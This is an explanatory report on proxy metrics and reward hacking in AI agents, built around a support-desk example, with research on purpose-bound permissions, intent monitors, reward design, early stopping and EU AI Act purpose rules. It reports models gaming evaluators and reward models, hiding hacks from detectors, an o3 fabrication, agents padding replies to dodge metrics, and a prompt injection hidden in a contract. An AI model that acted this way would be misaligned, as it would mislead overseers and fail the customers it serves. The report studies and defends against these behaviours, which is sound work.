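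Anthropic explains in its constitution why it prefers judgement and reasons to rules in most matters. Rules are predictable, violations are easy to spot, and users find them harder to argue away. But rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, and Anthropic also worries that a model trained to follow a rule even where it helps nobody may learn a worse general lesson, such as that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. Anthropic reserves absolute prohibitions for a few extreme cases.

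Explaining the reason for a rule also carries a risk, because the model can wrongly conclude that the reason does not apply in a particular case. Neither rules nor reasons are enough if the model understands the purpose and disregards it. OpenAI's o3, for example, planned a false kernel even though it recognised that the user did not want one. A written purpose can correct a misunderstanding, but training or some outside control is needed when the model disregards that purpose.

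### What it means for an action to be for a purpose

An outside control that enforces a purpose has to decide whether each action serves that purpose. This question arose in privacy rules long before it did with AI agents, because those rules often allow personal data to be used only for certain purposes. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) proposes that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning how to achieve that purpose.

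Their main example is a hospital doctor who takes an X-ray and sends it to his own private practice for a special test. Sending it for treatment is lawful, but he also earns money from it. In their model, the X-ray gives a clear diagnosis nine times out of ten. In the remaining cases the doctor needs the special test, which succeeds 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 points. If it loses 10% of its value with each step, diagnosing straight after a clear X-ray is worth 10.8 points, while sending the X-ray away first is worth 9.7. A doctor who planned only for treatment would therefore never send a clear X-ray, so an auditor who finds a record of one being sent knows that the doctor had another purpose.

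If the X-ray was unclear, the auditor can't tell why the doctor sent it, because a doctor interested only in treatment and one interested only in profit would both have done so. Records of behaviour can therefore prove that an action was not done for a particular purpose, but they can hardly ever prove that it was. Checking more cases helps, since a doctor who wants the fees has a motive to send clear X-rays too.

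Steps that carry no penalty need a further condition. Tschantz and colleagues call an action *redundant* if the rest of the sequence would have achieved the goal without it, and a redundant action is not for the goal. An action can be non-redundant without being necessary. A doctor who must consult one of two equally good specialists doesn't need either one in particular, but the consultation he chooses is for the diagnosis, because he would not have reached it without that consultation.

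The test gives a clear result for some of the support agent's actions. Asking a customer for a model number that is already in her order is redundant for fixing her router, though it can help the agent earn a reward for prompt replies. Closing the ticket is also redundant, because the router works just as well while the ticket is open, though closing it may help the desk keep track of its work.

To use the definition, an auditor needs a model of the agent's situation and a score for how well each outcome serves the purpose. A company that has not stated the purpose has neither. The definition also assumes that the agent plans well. An agent that plans badly may take a redundant step by mistake, so such a step is a reason to investigate, not proof that the agent has another aim.

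### Permissions tied to a purpose

Most security systems translate the purpose in advance into a list of what the agent may do, rather than judging the agent's plan. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that does this for agents that pass work to one another. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent gives the formatting to a second agent. If someone has hidden an instruction in the contract to send its restrictive clauses to an outside web address, the second agent may obey it.

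DelegateGuard is an ordinary program outside the language model, and it lets an agent move data only if all of these conditions are met:

- The agent proposing the action is the one that holds the permission.
- The purpose given for the action is the permitted purpose or a part of it.
- The permission covers the type of operation, such as reading or sending.
- It covers every label on the data, such as "confidential contract".
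- It covers the destination.
- Nobody has withdrawn this permission or any permission it came from.

When an agent delegates, it can pass on only the same permissions or narrower ones. In the example, the formatting agent may send text only to the user, so DelegateGuard stops it from sending to the outside address, whatever it has read. If the user cancels the task, every permission derived from it ends too.

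Tran-Truong and colleagues ran 45 attacks on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in five office workflows. DelegateGuard, a monitor that checks where data goes but not the content of messages, cut the number of attacks that leaked data from 38 (84%) to nine (20%), and the agents still completed all 45 ordinary tasks. All nine leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the agent's legitimate job is to post comments that outsiders can read. The researchers prove that no monitor of this kind can stop an agent from putting a secret into a message it is allowed to publish. In a related test, a filter that read the content stopped every leak but let only 20% of ordinary tasks finish.

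The protection also depends on what the initial grant permits. When the researchers added one outside address "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. This is another case of an unstated purpose, because nobody had justified the permission.

DelegateGuard ties permissions to purposes, but each purpose is only a text label, such as "contract.summarize/format". The program compares labels and cannot check whether an action helps with the summary. Most of the protection comes from the limits on data and destinations. On the support desk, these limits could stop an agent from emailing a customer's address to a stranger, but not from sending the customer a useless link, because the agent is allowed to reply to her.

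A system can also tailor an agent's permissions to each request. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) create a short-lived certificate from the user's own words. The certificate can narrow the agent's standing permissions but never widen them. If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the system hides the export tool from the agent, even if the agent may use it for other requests. A request to find duplicate records and delete the one the user approves needs two certificates, and the system issues the deletion certificate only after the user has chosen a record.

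In tests with real models, the full system carried out no unsafe action. However, it still accepted more authority than a request justified 9% to 27% of the time, always for drafts that it did not carry out. Zhu and Wang see the accuracy of the certificate as the main remaining problem. A computer still has to work out what the user meant, as in Lahiri's example of the duplicates.

### Profiles of what an agent is for

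An agent can stay within its permissions and still do work it was never meant for, as when somebody uses the router company's support agent to write a school essay. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Microsoft, November 2026), Copty, Haiby and colleagues try to detect this with an *intent profile*. The profile describes the agent's purpose, the tasks it may perform, the tools it may use and how, the data it may use, and what it must refuse or refer elsewhere. A language model compiles the profile from company policy, the agent's role description and its technical configuration. Where these conflict, company policy takes priority, followed by the role description and then the configuration.

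The researchers tested the profiles on 887 artificial interactions with 35 agents. A model sorted each interaction into one of four groups: legitimate, innocent but outside the agent's purpose, deliberate misuse, or attack. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 100% that falls when the model misses cases or raises false alarms. The average score across the four groups was 45% when the model read the original documents and 79% when it read the profile instead. For innocent requests outside the agent's purpose, the score rose from 8% to 76%.

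This difference is striking because the profile's content comes entirely from the same documents. With the originals, the model mostly misclassified requests outside the purpose as legitimate. Spelling out the boundaries seems to have made them much easier to apply. However, the language model that compiled the profiles had also judged which test cases to keep, so some of the gain may come from cases that suited how it interpreted the documents.

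A test on an existing benchmark avoids that problem. The researchers used more than 10,000 recorded runs in which a program had checked whether an attack on the agent succeeded. A monitor with the profile gave a run with a successful attack a higher suspicion score than a run without one about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a monitor with the agent's original configuration and 84% for one with neither. The benchmark contains no innocent requests outside an agent's purpose and no deliberate misuse by users, so the test does not measure how well profiles detect either in real use.

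Copty and colleagues also used the profile to rewrite or block unsuitable requests before they reached the agent. In simulations, the agent then responded properly in 85% of cases, averaged over the four groups, compared with 78% with an existing filter and 69% without protection. But its success on legitimate requests fell from 97% to 91%. If the same drop occurred at the support desk, 60 more of every thousand customers with legitimate requests would not get what they asked for, and a company that counted only blocked requests would not notice.

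## Revising the metrics and limiting how hard they are pushed

Even a company that has written down its purpose has to use metrics to train, select and manage its agents, and those metrics will not fully capture that purpose. The company can revise the metrics as it learns what they omit, build an agent that treats them as incomplete, add more metrics, or optimise less strongly for them.

### Changing the proxy at intervals

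Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about unlimited losses assumes a proxy that never changes. In the second half of their paper, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it, or switches the system off.

These checks do not guarantee a gain, because between two of them a system could destroy a large amount of community well-being for a tiny increase in revenue. If the person has to allow for that, the only safe choice is to switch the system off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system lowers an attribute omitted from the proxy only when doing so frees resources for attributes the proxy includes.

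The person should then build the proxy from the attributes that matter most at the moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rank attributes by *sensitivity*, which is roughly how much total value rises when a little more of the limited resource goes to that attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here U is total value, C is the amount of the resource in use, and sᵢ is the level of the attribute. If the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes, the system takes resources from places where they are worth less, so every small gain in the proxy also raises total value. Larger changes may not raise it, because the sensitivities shift as the state changes.

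In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest attribute matters most. At the start, revenue and engagement quality are at 1, with a sensitivity of 0.5, while diversity and well-being are at 7, with a sensitivity of 0.07. Revenue and engagement quality are therefore the right proxy. When all four reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the person should stop optimising. If the platform has already gone on until revenue and engagement quality are at 7 and diversity and well-being are at 1, the right proxy is diversity and well-being.

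This takes a lot of information. The person has to know the level of everything they value, including what the proxy omits, and how much a little more of each would be worth. They may also have to base a proxy on well-being, which is hard to measure. Occasional measurement might be enough. A quarterly survey is too slow to train a recommender on, but it could still show that the proxy needs changing.

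### Leaving everything else unchanged

A system could instead leave every attribute outside the proxy unchanged. Total value then changes only through the attributes in the proxy, so if the proxy values those as the person does, any gain in the proxy raises total value by the same amount. If the platform begins with all four attributes at 1 and most of its resource unused, it can raise revenue and engagement to 7 each while the other two stay at 1, for a total of 16, compared with 14.1 without the restriction.

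From the original starting point of 1, 1, 7 and 7, the same restriction prevents any improvement, because diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore combine the two methods. At each interval, the person names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system trades one against the other, keeping everything else fixed. The platform could trade diversity for revenue until both stand at 5, then do the same with well-being and engagement. The total would then be 20, the highest possible. They prove that, under their assumptions, the combined method always leads to the best state.

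Getting a system to leave alone things that nobody has listed is difficult. Researchers have tried penalising any large change to the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably. A rough version is easy for some software tasks. For example, a team could bar an agent that is speeding up a payment page from changing any text that customers see, which would protect the currency warning even if nobody had thought of it.

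### Faster systems need more frequent checks

If a system changes the world at speed v and people check it every t days, it can move the world a distance of v × t between checks. That distance must not exceed r, the radius of the region where gains in the proxy are real gains. So t can be at most r / v, and a system that works ten times as fast needs checking ten times as often.

Suppose the recommender platform starts with its attributes at 1, 1, 7 and 7, moves 0.1 units a day, and has a review every 30 days. (The speeds are illustrative.) On day 60, the reviewers find the attributes at about 4.8, 4.8, 5.2 and 5.2, and can stop very close to the best total. At 1 unit a day, the platform passes the best point after about six days. Its total falls back to its starting value after 13 days, and diversity and well-being reach zero after 14. The first review, with the same proxy and reviewers,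 comes more than two weeks too late.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Checking late does less damage if the system can detect when its objective no longer applies. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed a system that treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations they had in mind, and acts cautiously in others.

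In one example, a robot should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Its designer pictures only dirt and grass, and the reward ignores lava. On a map without lava, that reward produces the same behaviour as one that penalises lava, so the designer's choice is no evidence that lava is safe. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava.

The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour, by their own real standard, in the training situation. In symbols:

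P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

The stated reward is a list of weights w̃, the true one is w\*, and M̃ is the training situation. ξ is a route the robot might take there when it follows w̃, and φ(ξ) counts the route's features, such as squares of grass crossed. E is the average over such routes, and β is how good the designer is assumed to be at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward:

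P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) × exp(β w\* · φ̃) / Z(w\*)

P(w\*) is the probability of w\* before seeing the stated reward, and φ̃ is the average feature count that the stated reward produces in training. Z(w\*) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have chosen. A possible purpose therefore becomes more likely only if the stated reward serves it better than the alternatives would have.

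Suppose a company tests two rewards for its support agent on ten tickets, one for closing tickets and one for fixes that customers confirm, and chooses the first. The agent starts with even odds on whether the company wants closed tickets or solved problems. If all ten tickets were easy, and both rewards led to ten closed tickets and ten solved problems, the choice leaves the odds even. But suppose five were hard, and rewarding closures closed ten tickets and solved five problems, while rewarding confirmed fixes closed six and solved six. With β = 1, the agent's probability that the company wants closed tickets rises to 79%.

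That conclusion is sound only if the company compared the two rewards. If the ticketing software could count only closures, the company had no alternative to reject, and the formula leaves the odds even. An agent that wrongly assumes the company chose carefully will become confident in the wrong purpose, so the company has to tell it which rewards were available and which situations were tested.

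To act cautiously, the robot draws several possible rewards from this distribution and picks the route with the best worst-case result across them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this method on simulated maps with 5% lava. It made the robot less likely to enter lava than one that took its reward literally, even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Lava was harder to avoid when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

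Caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. The original method also works only with rewards that are weighted sums of features, whereas *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of possible rewards that the system can compute over.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) makes the method interactive and applies it before release. The system proposes new situations, the designer writes a reward that works in each, and the system uses all of these rewards together as evidence of what the designer intends. A support agent built this way could present the case of a router that failed a week after its warranty ended, so that the designer could address it before any customer wrote in with that problem.

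### Guardrails and paired metrics

Companies more often just add metrics. In a product experiment, a company gives a new version to a random share of its users and compares the results with the old version's. It chooses one metric to improve and a few *guardrail metrics*, which must not get worse by more than a set amount. Under a weighted score, a large gain in speed can make up for an unacceptable loss of quality, which a guardrail prevents. But optimisation can still push quality down to the limit, so the company should choose a limit it could accept permanently.

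A small trial can also miss real damage. Suppose customers normally reopen 10% of closed tickets, and the company tests each version of its agent on 2,000 tickets. Chance alone can shift the difference between the versions by almost two percentage points either way, so a real rise of one point would usually go unnoticed. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 15,000 tickets per version. The company should therefore require evidence that any rise is below its limit, which is a stricter test than finding no significant rise.

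A team can also pair each speed metric with a quality metric that should get worse if the speed comes from carelessness. For example, it can pair closures per hour with the *reopened-ticket rate*, the share of closed tickets that customers open again. This rate should rise if an agent just sends a link to a help page and closes the ticket, because a customer whose router still doesn't work will often reopen it.

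If customers never reopen solved tickets, the reopen rate is the share of tickets closed without a solution multiplied by the share of those that are reopened. An agent can therefore lower the rate by solving more problems or by discouraging customers from coming back. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed per hour | 10 | 15 |
| Share closed without a solution | 30% | 30% |
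| Share of those customers who reopen | 50% | 25% |
| Reopened-ticket rate | 15% | 7.5% |

Both of the company's metrics have improved, but the agent now leaves 4.5 problems an hour unsolved instead of 3. It might have produced these results by ending each reply with a list of 20 checks for the customer to complete before writing again.

The rate also misses customers who open a new ticket, phone, or switch providers, and faults that return after the company has stopped counting. It doesn't record needless refunds either, since a customer who gets one has no reason to complain. A router company's customers may also be unable to reopen a ticket online because they have no internet connection.

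The company could find many of these cases by calling customers who did not reopen their tickets. In 400 such calls, it would find about 71 unsolved problems at the rate in the "before" column and about 97 at the rate in the "after" column. As with earlier checks of this kind, the results should not count towards the agent's reward.

### Sets of metrics, people's accounts and those affected

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics without combining them into one score. They cite Andrew Likierman's argument that it is much harder to game several metrics at once. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including quality of work and mentoring. The telecommunications company SoftBank set metrics for three time horizons. A support desk could similarly track tickets closed today, tickets reopened this month and customers who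 renew next year.

A system can still game several metrics at once, especially if the same shortcut improves them all. An agent that sends careless replies improves its closures per hour, reply time and queue length, so tracking all three is hardly safer than tracking one. Rubrics are also sets of metrics, and the medical models described earlier scored higher on their rubrics while giving less appropriate answers.

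Thomas and Uminsky's account of English hospitals in the 2000s shows how pursuing one target can cause harm elsewhere. To meet a target for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff, left patients queuing in ambulances, or put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. A metric for cancelled operations would have detected only the first of these. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been. The survey was harder for hospitals to game because patients supplied the answers.

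Thomas and Uminsky also recommend combining metrics with qualitative accounts. They quote Chris Wiggins, chief data scientist at The New York Times, who points out that nobody can know in advance everything users will experience, so nobody can know which metrics would capture it. A manager who reads 20 support conversations a week would soon notice the list of 20 checks, but would probably miss a fault that affects one customer in a thousand. OpenAI's promise, after the flattering ChatGPT update, to give more weight to hands-on testers follows similar reasoning.

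Their last proposal is to involve the people a metric will affect, starting when the company chooses it. Customers could have explained that they can't reopen a ticket while offline, and staff who take over failed cases could have identified the problems that keep returning. Thomas and Uminsky support these proposals with cases and expert opinion, but do not test whether companies that adopt them get better results.

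### Revising rewards while a model trains

AI developers have begun to revise rewards during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe a system called Dynalize. A language model periodically reads answers from the model being trained, looks for bad habits the reward model seems to encourage, and writes penalties for them. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer.

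The researchers tested Dynalize on clinical counselling and creative writing. Training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. With Dynalize, training could continue longer and produced better results. The benefit remained even after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, which suggests that repairing the reward model once is not enough.

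The timing of revisions also matters. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues that a fixed rubric is often too strict early in training and too easy later, when a model can satisfy it with superficial shortcuts. It also criticises earlier methods that update the rubric only about once per pass through the training data, because the model changes faster than that. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) starts revising when rewards stay saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones, rather than on a fixed schedule. Saturation is a practical signal, but a model can also drift from its purpose while its scores still vary.

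In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person who changes the proxy knows what they want. Dynalize instead uses another language model to determine what counts as a bad habit, and that model may miss habits it shares.

Adding a small amount of reliable information to the training reward can stop a model from gaming it. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model whose reward depended on an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. After long training, its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. A support desk might similarly phone one customer in a hundred and use their answers in training. It would then need a separate sample of calls to check the agent.

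### A rule for when to stop

Developers also limit how hard a model is optimised, by penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues give some theoretical support for this with a theorem they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a fairly mild condition, however little information about people's preferences a proxy may contain, some proxy optimised at some level of pressure gives a better result than people had before using AI. The theorem does not show how to find that level.

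*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for finding a safe stopping point when optimising a proxy reward. It represents each way a system could behave as a point in space, whose coordinates record how often the system takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a system scores higher the further its point lies in that direction. The proxy and the true reward point in somewhat different directions, an angle θ apart.

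Suppose a person walking in a walled field is paid for distance travelled north. The direction that serves the real purpose is 30 degrees east or west of north, but the walker doesn't know which. In the open field, each metre north brings 0.87 metres of real progress. Then the walker reaches a wall and can go on only by following it 70 degrees west of north. Each metre along the wall still adds 0.34 metres to the distance north. It also brings 0.77 metres of real progress if the right direction is west of north, but loses 0.17 metres if it is east.

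Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its greatest possible rate. When θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half the greatest rate, so the walker stops at the wall. This prevents the loss, but the walker gives up the progress they might have made if the purpose lay to the west.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids with a cliff along one edge. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, and the rule prevented the fall every time. In the other experiments there was no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward. The average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in randomly generated worlds to about 44% in the cliff worlds. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

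To use the rule, a developer needs an upper limit on the angle. The researchers could calculate the angle because they had generated both rewards. A company would have to estimate it, perhaps from expert judgements, and if the estimate is too low, the result can be as bad as without the rule. The developer also has to measure how often the system takes each action in each situation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest sampling its behaviour, but warn that this could be expensive and imprecise.

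Another way to limit optimisation is to avoid choosing the highest-scoring option. Thomas and Uminsky mention Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers*, which choose at random among high-scoring options. Suppose a company has 1,000 versions of its support agent, and one has the ticketing fault described earlier. That version will almost certainly score highest, although its expected true quality is 0. Choosing at random from the top 100 gives an expected quality of about 1.74, because 99 of them are sound. However, it usually passes over the best sound version, which would probably have scored above 3.

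### The case for a limit in principle

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that general-purpose AI needs such a limit even before anyone has seen a decline. Training never satisfies an objective perfectly, and no objective captures everything its developers want. Whether this does serious harm depends on how common very large errors are. Developers can't measure that because they can't write down the true goal to compare with the proxy. Strong optimisation may also lead agents to resist correction, which could make a mistake irreversible. The paper therefore recommends stopping optimisation early, with a safety margin, or using a model with less capacity.

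Nobody can tell how large a margin to leave without knowing where the breaking point is, and the paper gives no figure. It also lists early stopping among the reasons why models fail to satisfy their objectives, so the proposed remedy makes that failure worse while limiting the harm from objectives that don't match their intended purpose.

The breaking point may be partly predictable, though. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used a handful of smaller training runs to build a simulator that predicts when reward hacking will become dominant in a larger run. The simulator predicts a likely range because the point varied considerably even when they repeated the same run. They used it to choose the order of training tasks, and found orders that allowed 96.6% more training before hacking set in.

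A developer with an independent measure of quality can also save copies of the model during training and go back to the best one. In the meta-evaluation experiment, the researchers could have avoided the collapse by stopping training when accuracy on a separate set of problems peaked, though the evaluator would still have had its weakness.

Both methods depend on detecting the problem. SimHack predicts only hacking that a detector can catch, and Deng and colleagues warn that intervening during training can teach models to hide it. The penalties in Dynalize raise the same concern. Going back to a saved copy does not undo harm that has already happened outside the laboratory. The argument for a limit in principle is therefore strongest for agents that could do irreversible damage, and much weaker for a support agent whose mistakes a company can find and correct.

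A developer who stops early may also lose customers to a rival who does not. Past the breaking point, the rival's product is worse, so buyers who can judge results should prefer the first developer's, but those who compare benchmark scores may choose the rival's because its score is still rising. If the developer stops well before the breaking point, as often happens under Karwowski and colleagues' rule, the rival's product may be better.

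A limit that applied to every developer would remove this disadvantage, but someone would have to decide how to measure optimisation. A cap on training time would not stop a company from generating thousands of answers and selecting the one with the highest score. A cap on how far a model's behaviour moves from that of the original model would cover both training and selection, but the safe distance differs between systems. The legal reasoning model described earlier lost accuracy after a very small change, so a cap strict enough for that model could prevent useful improvements in many others.

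## Purpose requirements in law and standards

The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to write down what an AI system is for, and some of those must also record what it is designed to optimise. The Act sets no general limit on how hard a company may optimise a system. Data protection law has long required organisations to state why they collect personal data, and several voluntary standards cover the purpose of an AI system.

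### What the AI Act means by "intended purpose"

Most of the Act's duties fall on a system's *provider*, the company that develops it, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation or person that uses the system professionally. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the *intended purpose* as the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions. The provider's manual, technical documentation, advertisements and public statements count as evidence of this purpose.

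An intended purpose under the Act may describe a use without specifying the result people want from it. "Answering router customers' questions by chat" could qualify, although it doesn't specify whether a refund counts as solving a problem. If the agent sends every customer a link to a help page, it does its job badly, but the company is still using it as intended. The Act comes closer to specifying the result when it defines a system's *performance* as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. Under that definition, tickets closed per hour measure performance only to the extent that they show the agent is answering questions properly.

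### How the purpose fixes the risk class

The Act's heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as sorting CVs, managing workers, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I.

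The provider makes this classification itself, under the supervision of national authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. It excludes systems used only for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or performance optimisation, with no bearing on safety, unless their failure would endanger people's health or safety. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would normally fall outside the definition, unless it could close the doors on a passenger.

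Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a provider can't avoid the high-risk class by excluding a use in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote that use. For example, a system counts as high-risk if the terms forbid hiring decisions but the provider's website shows the system ranking applicants. The draft is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

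### What the provider of a high-risk system must write

The provider must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended, and estimate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must also test the system before release, against metrics and thresholds set in advance and suited to the intended purpose. The instructions for deployers must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and performance limits, according to the Commission's *Article 13* page.

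The law requires providers to record a system's objective alongside its purpose in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, which include the intended purpose, "what the system is designed to optimise for", possible unintended outcomes, and an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate. The provider prepares this documentation for national authorities and outside assessors but does not have to publish it, and the instructions for deployers need not mention the objective.

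These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 regulation postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules, and the start of enforcement | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
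| High-risk systems in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already in use before its compliance date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### When someone changes the purpose

Suppose a router company buys an AI support agent and starts using it to score the staff who take over failed cases, so that managers can consult the scores in performance reviews. The company has changed the agent's intended purpose to include managing workers, which is a high-risk use. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the company becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

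The seller then stops being the provider of that system. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the seller has to give the company the necessary documentation, tell it about known failures, and allow technical access for testing. The seller doesn't have to do this if it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. However, an exclusion alone won't keep the seller's own product out of the high-risk class if the marketing contradicts it.

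The Act treats a change of objective differently. If the company stops rewarding confirmed fixes and rewards closures instead, the agent still answers router customers by chat, so its intended purpose is the same. For a high-risk system, the change could still be a *substantial modification* if it was not planned for in the original assessment and affects compliance with the Act's requirements. The provider of such a system also has to record relevant changes in the technical documentation. For an ordinary support agent, the switch has no consequence under the Act.

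### Models with no single purpose

A law built around intended purpose is hard to apply to a model that can write poems, debug software and answer customers. The think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to identify. The Act partly addresses this by regulating the underlying models separately, according to what they can do.

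*Annex XI* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document the tasks the model is meant to perform, its acceptable use policy and what it is designed to optimise for. The last of these may be easier to state than the model's purpose. A developer can say that it trained the model first to predict text, then to win people's approval and pass software tests, without claiming that any of these is what the model is for.

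The developer gives this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies that build products on the model receive different information. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the intended tasks, the use policy and some information on the training data, but not the objective. These rules did not yet apply in April 2025, when OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to ChatGPT's training reward. Today the AI Office could ask about such a change, but the list would not entitle a company building a support agent on the model to be told about it.

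The intended-purpose test applies to *general-purpose AI systems*, such as a general chatbot. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider counts as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. This gives providers a reason to state limits, but a list of exclusions describes purpose poorly, because "not for hiring, credit or exams" would fit a support agent, a recipe finder and a chess tutor equally well.

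Several companies may also shape the finished product. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes between those who develop the model, fine-tune it, build it into a product, and use that product. Any of them can introduce their own objective. Even users can do so, by choosing the version that closes the most tickets.

### Purpose limitation in data protection law

Under Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, organisations must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, included a similar principle in its 1980 privacy guidelines.

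Some new uses of personal data are compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected. Unless the person has consented or a law provides for the new use, the organisation has to consider how closely the new use is linked to the original purpose, the circumstances in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, what could happen to the people concerned, and what safeguards exist. A router company that collects connection logs to repair faults could probably use them to find a fault affecting a whole street, but selling them to an advertiser would be much harder to justify.

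Purpose limitation restricts what an organisation may do with data, but problems with a support agent usually come from what the company rewards. An agent trained to close tickets and an agent trained to solve problems can read the same messages for the same declared purpose, "customer support". Both may comply with the rule, which does not favour the one that helps customers.

Other parts of the GDPR may cover some side effects. Article 5 also requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary, so an agent should not ask for needless details just to earn its reward for prompt replies. When a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects, the person concerned can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. This information might reveal a hidden objective, but few disputes about a router would have serious enough effects to qualify.

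### NIST, ISO and model cards

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, is voluntary, but its questions about objectives are better. In the part called *Map*, an organisation documents a system's intended purposes, its users and their expectations, the setting, the business value, and the assumptions behind all of these. The organisation also records its own goals for using AI. Under *Measure*, it documents which risks and qualities it will not or cannot measure, and under *Manage*, it decides whether the system achieves its intended purposes and whether to go ahead.

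For the support agent, the entry on unmeasured qualities would include patience and candour. A manager who has just written that down may hesitate to choose the agent on closures alone. However, the framework is voluntary, and a company that uses it can fill it in badly without breaking any rule.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Under the standard, the organisation considers the intended purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, assesses their possible effects on people and society, and specifies requirements for new systems. The standard's guidance suggests documenting why the organisation is developing a system and what its goals are. Outside auditors can certify a company's management system against the standard, but a company with its procedures in order could hold a certificate and still run an agent that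 closes tickets without solving the problems they report.

*Model cards*, short documents that accompany a trained model, were proposed by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). One section covers intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. The paper's sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs lists light entertainment as an intended use and rules out detecting emotions. Another section covers the metrics and the reasons for choosing them. A support agent's card would naturally explain closures per hour there, but this section describes how the developer evaluated the model, which can differ from what it trained the model to do.

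### Would the support agent's target come to light?

Suppose the router company builds its own agent on a general-purpose model and keeps whichever version closes the most tickets per hour. The company is both the provider and the deployer, because it puts the agent to use under its own name.

Answering questions about routers is not on the high-risk list, so the company needs no technical file, but it must make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI system. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the 2026 amendments did not defer this duty. The GDPR also requires the company to tell customers why it uses their data. It could meet both duties without mentioning closures per hour, so most support agents' targets would stay hidden.

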